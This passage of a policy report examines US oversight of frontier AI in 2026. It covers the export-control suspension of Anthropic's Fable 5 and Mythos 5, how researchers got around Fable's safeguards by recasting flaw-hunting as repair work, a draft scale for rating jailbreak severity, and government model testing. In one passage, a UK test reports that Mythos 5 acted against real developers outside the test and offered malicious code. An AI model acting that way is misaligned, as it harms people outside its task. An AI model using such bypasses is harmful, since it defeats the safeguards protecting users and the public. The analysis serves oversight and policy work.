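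The Federation wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Outside assessors would probably catch technical errors, although adding them to a 30-day review would be difficult. They would do less to limit the influence of the NSA's own interests, because the agency belongs to the Defense Department and already works with some of these centers. The Federation's other proposal, public criteria for trusted partners, would be easier to adopt and would not expose the benchmark.

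### Smaller developers and the right to object

Smaller developers complain that they have to guess where the threshold is, while the largest companies helped shape the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), a coalition from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework.

Most small companies face little practical burden for now, since their models are probably well below any threshold based on the best hacking systems. The order also lets any developer ask whether its model is covered. The effect on competition is a more serious concern. Nolan reported that some open-model developers expect customers to prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". Others think the exclusion helps companies trying to catch up, because they avoid the review. Both effects could be real, and without the text a small developer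 cannot tell which matters more for its business.

Early access to a model is also valuable, and the government has a say in who gets it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, suggests that an administration could secretly give one political party early access before an election and deny it to the other. There is no sign that this has happened. The government says it draws the partners from developers' confidential customer lists. That is a reason not to publish their names, but the government could still publish the criteria for choosing them.

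A developer that disagrees with a designation has no formal way to appeal. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Most executive orders include this clause, and it does not prevent lawsuits under other laws. Defenders of the order could argue that there is nothing to appeal, because a designation imposes no duties and a developer can refuse to share its model.

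That argument was reasonable on June 2 but soon became hard to sustain. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. The Center for American Progress argues that every developer will now see an implied threat in a "voluntary" request. Two weeks after the export order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the same day the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the arrangement as a de facto system of preapproval. The foundation and the center disagree about much else in technology policy, which makes their agreement here more persuasive.

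Informal pressure is also harder to challenge than a licensing rule. A developer could challenge the denial of a license in court, but if it agrees to an informal request, a judge has little to review. The ban on licensing in Section 3(c) may have left developers with less protection than a licensing law would, since a law could include deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal.

Some supporters of stronger regulation still see value in the order. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark for dangerous abilities is a sounder basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked. Biden's order relied mainly on a compute threshold, a cruder measure than a direct test of hacking ability. But a mandatory system would need evidence that its test works, and the NSA has published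 none about its own.

### The nuclear precedent

The government had already helped to define one AI hazard in secret, with much less controversy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing and making nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, even if a private person produced it, unless the government declassifies it. Sharing it without permission can be a crime. AI companies therefore cannot easily write a detailed definition of dangerous nuclear knowledge or test for it on their own. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, can do both.

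The National Nuclear Security Administration began examining Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. It then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests on artificial prompts. It caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and did not flag any harmless ones.

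The classifier made more mistakes with real users. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some people who were only discussing them, and Anthropic relied on a second system to review the flagged conversations. False alarms are hard to avoid when dangerous conversations are rare. If 10 of every million conversations about nuclear topics were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would catch nine or ten dangerous conversations and flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

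Although the classifier is a safeguard rather than a capability threshold, it shows that a security agency can keep the details of a hazard secret while a company publishes how well the resulting tool works. The NSA could similarly release its benchmark's error rates, or the number of models it has tested and designated.

The legal position is different for cyber because no statute makes knowledge of software flaws secret from the moment someone discovers them. Private researchers find, sell and publish flaws. Few people outside government have a legitimate need for the design of a nuclear weapon, but software companies need information about flaws to fix their products, so a law that classified all of it would hurt defenders at least as much as attackers. The executive branch can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The NSA can therefore keep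 its own benchmark secret, but it cannot classify the hacking ability of a company's model.

The order does not fill this gap. According to Just Security, an online law journal, the order cites no statute that could support mandatory licensing, and the courts would quickly block an attempt to impose licensing without such a statute. The NNSA could rely on a law that already applied to every AI company, whereas the NSA needs developers to cooperate or other officials to put pressure on them. Congress could give the cyber threshold a firmer basis, but some legislators do not want the NSA to be in charge of it. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

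## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting both models down for everyone. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days earlier, gave the government no power to keep an AI model off the market. Officials thought users could get around Fable's safeguards and reach the hacking abilities of the model underneath. Anthropic said the bypass had produced only minor results, which other public models could match. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had added a new safeguard and promised closer cooperation, but the two sides never agreed on how to judge such a model.

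### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on June 9. Fable 5, the public version, passed requests about hacking or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive security work. A source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

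On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

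Accounts of the next day conflict. In a post reported by Tom's Hardware, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to Anthropic who denied this, saying that the company never refused to fix anything and that officials, in their first call, demanded it take Fable down within 90 minutes but gave no details.

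The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide, and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1.

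### Two ways to judge the same model

Assessors' conclusions about Fable depended heavily on whether they judged it with its safeguards on or off, and on what they compared it with.

| Baseline | Safeguards off (the underlying model) | Safeguards on (what Amazon got from Fable 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Other public models | Better at hacking, by Anthropic's own description | No better, according to Anthropic's tests |
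| No AI at all | Much more help to an attacker | Some help, since attackers can also use information about flaws |

Officials were mainly concerned with the underlying model. One told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This is a kind of capability threshold, but it is defined by a product instead of an ability, so other developers could not easily tell whether their models met it.

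It was also hard to tell whether the order applied a capability threshold or targeted one company. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had inflamed tensions by choosing an outside reviewer whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". But a threshold set in good faith at Mythos's level would also have covered only Anthropic, because no other company had released a model that officials considered as capable.

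Anthropic based its defense on what the bypass had produced. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. This defense compared Fable with other available models, whereas Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Under that baseline, Amazon's results would have counted as help to an attacker even if several other models offered the same help.

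Developers such as OpenAI test a model first without refusals, to measure its abilities, and then with safeguards, to decide on release. The UK AI Security Institute also switches off some safeguards to find a model's maximum ability, according to Pinsent Masons. When the institute did this with Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, the model acted against real software developers outside the test and offered one of them malicious code, which the developer rejected. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute found no real-world harm and said the conditions did not reflect how Anthropic's customers use the model. A test with safeguards switched off is good evidence of what someone who stole the model could do with it, but weak evidence about ordinary users.

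Amazon's report mattered only for the second stage. Anthropic had openly described how good the underlying model was at hacking, and officials had raised no objection before the release. The report could justify a sudden shutdown only if it showed that Fable's safeguards failed to contain that ability.

### The case for the order

Officials had good reason to worry about the underlying model. The UK institute had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offense than any model it had tested before, according to The Next Web (2026). Mythos was also the first model to complete both simulated networks the institute uses to test hacking.

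US intelligence agencies had seen something similar on their own systems. At a Senate hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An official later said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had exploited them in that time, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* identifies the model as Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. The exercise supports the officials' view of what such a model could do in the wrong hands, but it did not test Mythos 5 or Fable's safeguards.

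The best evidence against the safeguards came from the UK institute. On the day of the release, the head of its red team, Xander Davies, wrote that within a few hours his colleagues had developed a bypass that got malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps with software tools. He called this "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) could not establish whether the work had influenced the order. The institute's findings look more worrying than Amazon's report because the requests were malicious and the model sometimes acted on them. A foreign intelligence service could also spend far longer than a few days on the problem.

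Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks. If so, safeguards mainly delay misuse, and an assessor should care a great deal about what the model can do without them. Even a filter that stopped 99% of attempts could fail against a persistent attacker. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says it also monitors for attacks and keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate them. That would help against someone who makes 100 suspicious requests from one account, but less against someone who spreads them over many accounts.

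Officials could also argue that a mistaken shutdown is easier to reverse than a successful attack on a power grid or a bank. One source told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

### The case against it

Anthropic repeated Amazon's work with other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable had found. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, so an attacker could have got this kind of help without Fable.

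These tests came from the company with the most to gain from them, but an outside expert reached a similar conclusion. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. According to Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026), she found that Fable had refused a direct request to look for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the same job as ordinary repair work. Moussouris argued that defenders need this help and that Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse for defense. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) gives a somewhat more serious account from people familiar with Amazon's concerns. They said the worry was that Fable would write "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams use these routinely, but they also bring an attacker closer to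 a working exploit.

Administration officials went further and told Fox Business that the bypass had opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. They have published no evidence for this, and Anthropic and Moussouris both contradict it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) apparently does too. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. If both accounts are right, weak safeguards are an unlikely reason for the order, although CAISI may have formed its opinion only after the order was issued.

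About 100 security professionals argued in an open letter that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that AI had been doing such work at superhuman levels since the year before. Anthropic, by contrast, claims that Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model, but denied that the bypass had reached those abilities. The UK institute's results support Anthropic's view of the model. The signatories had a stronger case that the order harmed defenders, who lost a useful tool while Chinese models kept improving.

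Anthropic also argued that the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases, because testers can find a narrow bypass for any model. This would be true of a rule against all bypasses, but the argument is less convincing if the rule applies only to models as capable as Mythos, as officials seem to have intended.

On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about Amazon's report, but the British findings leave more doubt about the safeguards than the company admitted. That doubt could have supported a short pause to repair Fable, but it does not explain why the order included Mythos 5, which never had Fable's filters and was available only to selected partners.

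### A letter instead of a rule

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell one company that it needs a license to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told Congress that, unlike a license application, a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). A letter also does not need a published threshold. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework plausible on its face but called the letter "standardless".

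The letter cited two legal provisions. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) concluded that the government had a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

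Lawyers mainly questioned whether using a model is an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But Fable's users send questions and get answers without ever seeing the model's weights or code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

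Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a reply the department might make based on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If users can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access might amount to handing over the technology. But the rules exempt object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from this kind of control, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

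Rozenshtein offers another theory, that some of the model's answers count as controlled technology because they contain information needed for cyberattack tools. Fable's safeguards would then matter legally, because a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if they could not block those answers. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority. Such lawsuits are difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't easily win by showing that their evidence was weak. The department lifted the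 controls a week after the suit, which left little for a judge to block.

The export-control order did not strictly contradict the executive order's disclaimer about licensing, because the disclaimer left the government's powers under other laws unchanged. But sources told Fox Business that officials had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the executive order. On June 12, the agencies still had seven weeks to write the threshold, so Anthropic had no official definition to check its model against.

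Officials soon connected the two openly. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary path. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A licensing system also grants approval, but in this case there was no published test for it.

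A private letter is useful in an emergency because it works within hours and does not reveal to other countries what the government has found. But officials could have explained the order publicly once the models were offline. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested public guidance on the threat, on what Anthropic had to do about it, and on whether other models might face the same treatment. Mayer Brown proposed that the bureau eventually publish a control based on technical parameters, so that all developers would know which abilities concern the government.

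### The settlement and the promised severity scale

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the filter would also block harmless requests more often during routine programming, much as Moussouris had predicted. The company still considered the problem minor and maintained that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

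Anthropic also made four broader commitments. It would give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the testing. It would quickly tell officials about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse. It would provide teams and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry-wide security standard. Fortune (2026) interpreted the plan as an attempt to address security concerns early and avoid further release delays. The commitments did not specify what test result would justify blocking a model.

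The standard most relevant to the dispute was a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is. Anthropic said it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it published an early version after Fable returned. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws.

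The draft rates bypasses from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor adds up scores for four things:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could discover or obtain it

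If the first score is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the bypass 0, however easy it is to use. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating, which the assessor can raise if, for example, the bypass has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

The scale would not have settled the argument over Amazon's bypass. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, both the first score and the rating would have been zero. If officials were right that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities, the rating would have been at or near the top. Using the scale would at least have required both sides to state what they were comparing Fable with and to test the claim that mattered most.

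The baseline in the draft rises as other available tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have scored high because no other tool could find it, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for deciding what to repair first, since an attacker gains nothing by bypassing Fable's safeguards to get what a free tool provides. However, a bypass of Fable also scores lower whenever a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even though attackers as a group are then better off. A fixed baseline, like the one in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, avoids this problem.

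The draft also leaves open who assigns the scores. Adam Gleave, whose nonprofit FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside findings but dispute how serious a bypass is, set their own deadlines for fixing it and do not guarantee that they will act. A shared scale would narrow those disputes only if someone other than the developer could assign the score. Anthropic has asked for comments on the draft, but as of early December 2026 neither the government nor the industry seems to have adopted it, and no final version appears to have come out.

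## Standards bodies: NIST's testing centre, consensus standards and China's committee

Anthropic's draft severity scale for bypasses is an attempt at a shared standard, which a standards body would normally write. Standards bodies publish drafts of their terms and test methods, take comments and revise the text until no major participant still objects. They usually let others decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, wrote in 2023 that its AI Risk Management Framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

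NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models itself, including some that developers have not yet released. In 2026 that work drew CAISI into a dispute with the intelligence agencies.

### What CAISI tests

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The last change followed an executive order that required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) shows that the new term keeps the old legal definition of AI, so it covers ordinary software.

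Under the mandate set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI must make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security. It must focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is open-ended but doesn't mention persuasion or loss of control, and the focus on "demonstrable" risks favors hazards that a laboratory can measure now. CAISI must also look for backdoors in foreign models, oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help ensure US dominance of international standards. These duties are unusual for a testing body and give Chinese developers a reason to doubt its neutrality.

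By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five developers. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI dated from 2024 and had since been renegotiated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs on May 5. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none for testing, and experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations.

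NIST did not say which hazards the 40 evaluations covered, but the published ones give some idea. In 2024 CAISI's predecessor and the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's o1 on hacking, biology and software development. In 2025 CAISI also measured how often models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated Chinese government narratives, a hazard that none of the leading American developers has in its safety framework.

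### One evaluation in detail

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK institute tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release for download. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The first, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets toward a working exploit. In the second, the model tries to take over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

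| | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | Kimi K3 (Chinese) | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the exploit benchmark | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to the point of running the attacker's own code | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that conquered the whole network | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

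The two institutes published the number of attempts, so outsiders can judge how reliable the results are. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and a difference between six and seven successes is almost no evidence that the true rates differ.

Results also depend on the scoring rule. In its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI counted a scenario as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds a tenth of the time would pass under that rule about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16). Kimi K3 could therefore be accurately reported either as failing nine times out of ten or as likely to solve the network in 16 attempts. A standards body is well placed to get agreement on a scoring rule.

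The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. They cautioned that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They did not say whether the model was too dangerous to publish, and CAISI has no threshold for deciding that.

### From managing misuse to measuring it

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), NIST's broadest guidance on dangerous capabilities, describes how developers should test for and manage deliberate misuse of their models. Separate appendices cover chemical and biological weapons and cyberattack, the hazards now named in CAISI's mandate. NIST issued the second draft in January 2025, days before President Trump took office, and appears not to have published a final version.

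Later documents deal more with measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on automated tests in early 2026, noting that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". A companion document covers the statistics of such tests. In August, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST proposed a four-stage method for organizations to design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. This method is useful to a hospital or bank choosing software, but if every AI developer designed its own tests, their results would be no easier to compare than they are now.

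On November 24, NIST released the draft most relevant to capability thresholds, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until February 22, 2027. Most biological thresholds depend on uplift, but developers measure it against different baselines. A common method could at least get them to report the same details, such as who took part, for how long, and what the comparison group was allowed to use. Readers would then know whether two companies had measured the same thing, even if the companies still disagreed about how much uplift is too much.

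In October, the private company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A chemistry benchmark was needed because Anthropic was still relying on expert judgment in that field in September.

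### The contest over who tests models

In the spring of 2026 the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies disagreed over who should evaluate new models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* reported in May that the White House seemed to prefer the intelligence agencies. The immediate cause was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose skill at hacking had alarmed officials. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for those agencies not to get early access to such models, though he wanted Commerce involved too.

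CAISI was in a weak position. In April the White House had removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, and adds that in May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the new testing agreements and gave no explanation. On June 2 Executive Order 14409 made the director of the NSA responsible for the cyber threshold.

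A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order (summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter to two White House officials, asking them to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports had warned American companies about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He did not oppose the NSA's new role and thought the two bodies should work together.

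There seems to be no public reply to Budd, and nobody has announced the end of the pause, which was only partial in practice. Three weeks after the letter, CAISI published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that the Chinese model was about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model released in February and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Results for Kimi K3, also a Chinese model, followed within a week, and NIST lists an item on a third Chinese model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August. Yet in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research, and reported that in August Congress had started asking why.

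These accounts fit together if the pause mainly affected American models. Even the Kimi K3 assessment gives the leading US models' scores only as a group. But CAISI seems to have published no report devoted to an American model since 2024, well before the order, so the pause may have kept less information from the public than the headlines suggested. The larger problem is that more than 40 evaluations have produced so little that outsiders can compare with the developers' own system cards.

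The contest over testing left responsibility awkwardly divided. The NSA director sets the cyber threshold, while the Commerce Department was still managing reviews of unreleased models in October. That month the NSA joined CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in issuing voluntary guidance on AI incidents (NSA, 2026), so the two sides do cooperate. CAISI has lost standing. Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI to report informally to one of its offices.

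Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings. Others hope that closeness to the president will bring CAISI more money and attention. Both could happen, but a testing body depends on people believing its results. An informal reporting line to the White House makes CAISI's results harder to believe, especially when it assesses a company the president dislikes.

### What other standards count as a hazard

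Outside the US government, standards writers differ widely on what can go wrong. MLCommons, an industry consortium, writes safety tests for chatbots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI. CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts, are writing standards to support the EU AI Act. In China, the main body is TC260, a national committee for cybersecurity standards. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, have jointly written a framework closer to those of Western developers.

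| Standard | A telling phrase | What it treats as the hazard | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | Answers that "enable, encourage, or endorse" a harm | What a chatbot says | MLCommons assigns grades; customers decide |
| ISO/IEC | Risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | Anything that affects an organization's goals | The organization |
| CEN-CENELEC | The "probability of an occurrence of harm", combined with its severity (from the AI Act) | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Legislators in outline, companies in detail |
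| TC260 | "Inciting subversion of state power" | Mainly forbidden content | TC260 sets pass marks |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | "Red lines", meaning intolerable thresholds | Dangerous capabilities | The developer |

MLCommons released its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. Weapons of mass destruction are one of its twelve hazard categories, which also include violent crime, hate, defamation and bad specialist advice. The benchmark grades a chatbot by the share of its answers that break the rules, mostly in comparison with reference models, and the top grade requires that fewer than 1 in 1,000 do so. The benchmark measures behavior, so a model that could design a pathogen but always refuses would score much better than a weak model that praises terrorism. CAISI's tests with safeguards off would probably reverse that ranking. The grades are therefore most useful to a business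 choosing a chatbot for its website.

ISO and IEC offer even less guidance on where to set a threshold. Their 2023 standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, describes the procedures an organization should have for identifying and treating risks. The definition of risk they draw on covers unexpected outcomes, both good and bad, and doesn't mention death or injury. A developer could be certified under this standard with any biological threshold it chose.

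The European standards will have more legal force. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the AI Act. But the current program covers "high-risk" uses, such as hiring software or medical devices. Dangerous abilities in general-purpose models fall under the Code of Practice.

TC260, China's committee, is the most prescriptive of these standards bodies. Its 2024 requirements for public chatbots, which became a national standard the following year, list 31 risks in five groups. The first group concerns "core socialist values" and includes subversion, separatism and damage to the national image. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. None of the 31 is specifically about biological weapons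 or cyberattack. The requirements also specify how to test a model. The developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

The pass marks make the standard easy to enforce, and the choice of hazards gives Chinese developers a strong reason to train their models against political content but much less reason to train them against hacking. CAISI found that the safeguards of both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 allowed the models to help develop exploits. This fits those incentives, but it is weak evidence of a connection because the developers may have had other reasons.

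In a separate governance framework published in September 2024, TC260 also warned that AI could help non-experts obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that AI might one day try to "seize control from humans". The framework did not include a test or pass mark.

The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to doing so. It sets a "yellow line" below each red line as an early warning, similar to Google DeepMind's alert threshold. When the laboratory applied the framework to recent models, it found that none had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow lines for biology and chemistry. It thus defined and applied a threshold for persuasion, a category OpenAI had dropped from its own framework three months before the Shanghai framework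 was published.

The most recent definition backed by Chinese institutions is broader. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference that sorts risks into five areas. They place loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities in the gravest area, "Catastrophic and Existential Risks". They want developers to set capability thresholds in advance wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. However, they regard crime, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing for now because those harms are already happening. The report represents no country's position, and its contributors include Europeans as well as Chinese companies such as Huawei and Baidu.

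### Whether consensus can define danger

Consensus standards have two advantages. An open process lets people outside the leading companies see a draft and object before it takes effect, which only a small group could do with the NSA's threshold. A published method also lets others repeat the test. A laboratory that doubts the Kimi K3 benchmark score can download the model and run the same 41 tasks.

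But some standards bodies restrict access to their work. ISO sells its standards, so a critic may have to pay to read one. MLCommons keeps half of its roughly 24,000 prompts secret so that developers cannot train for the test, a compromise that the NSA could also adopt.

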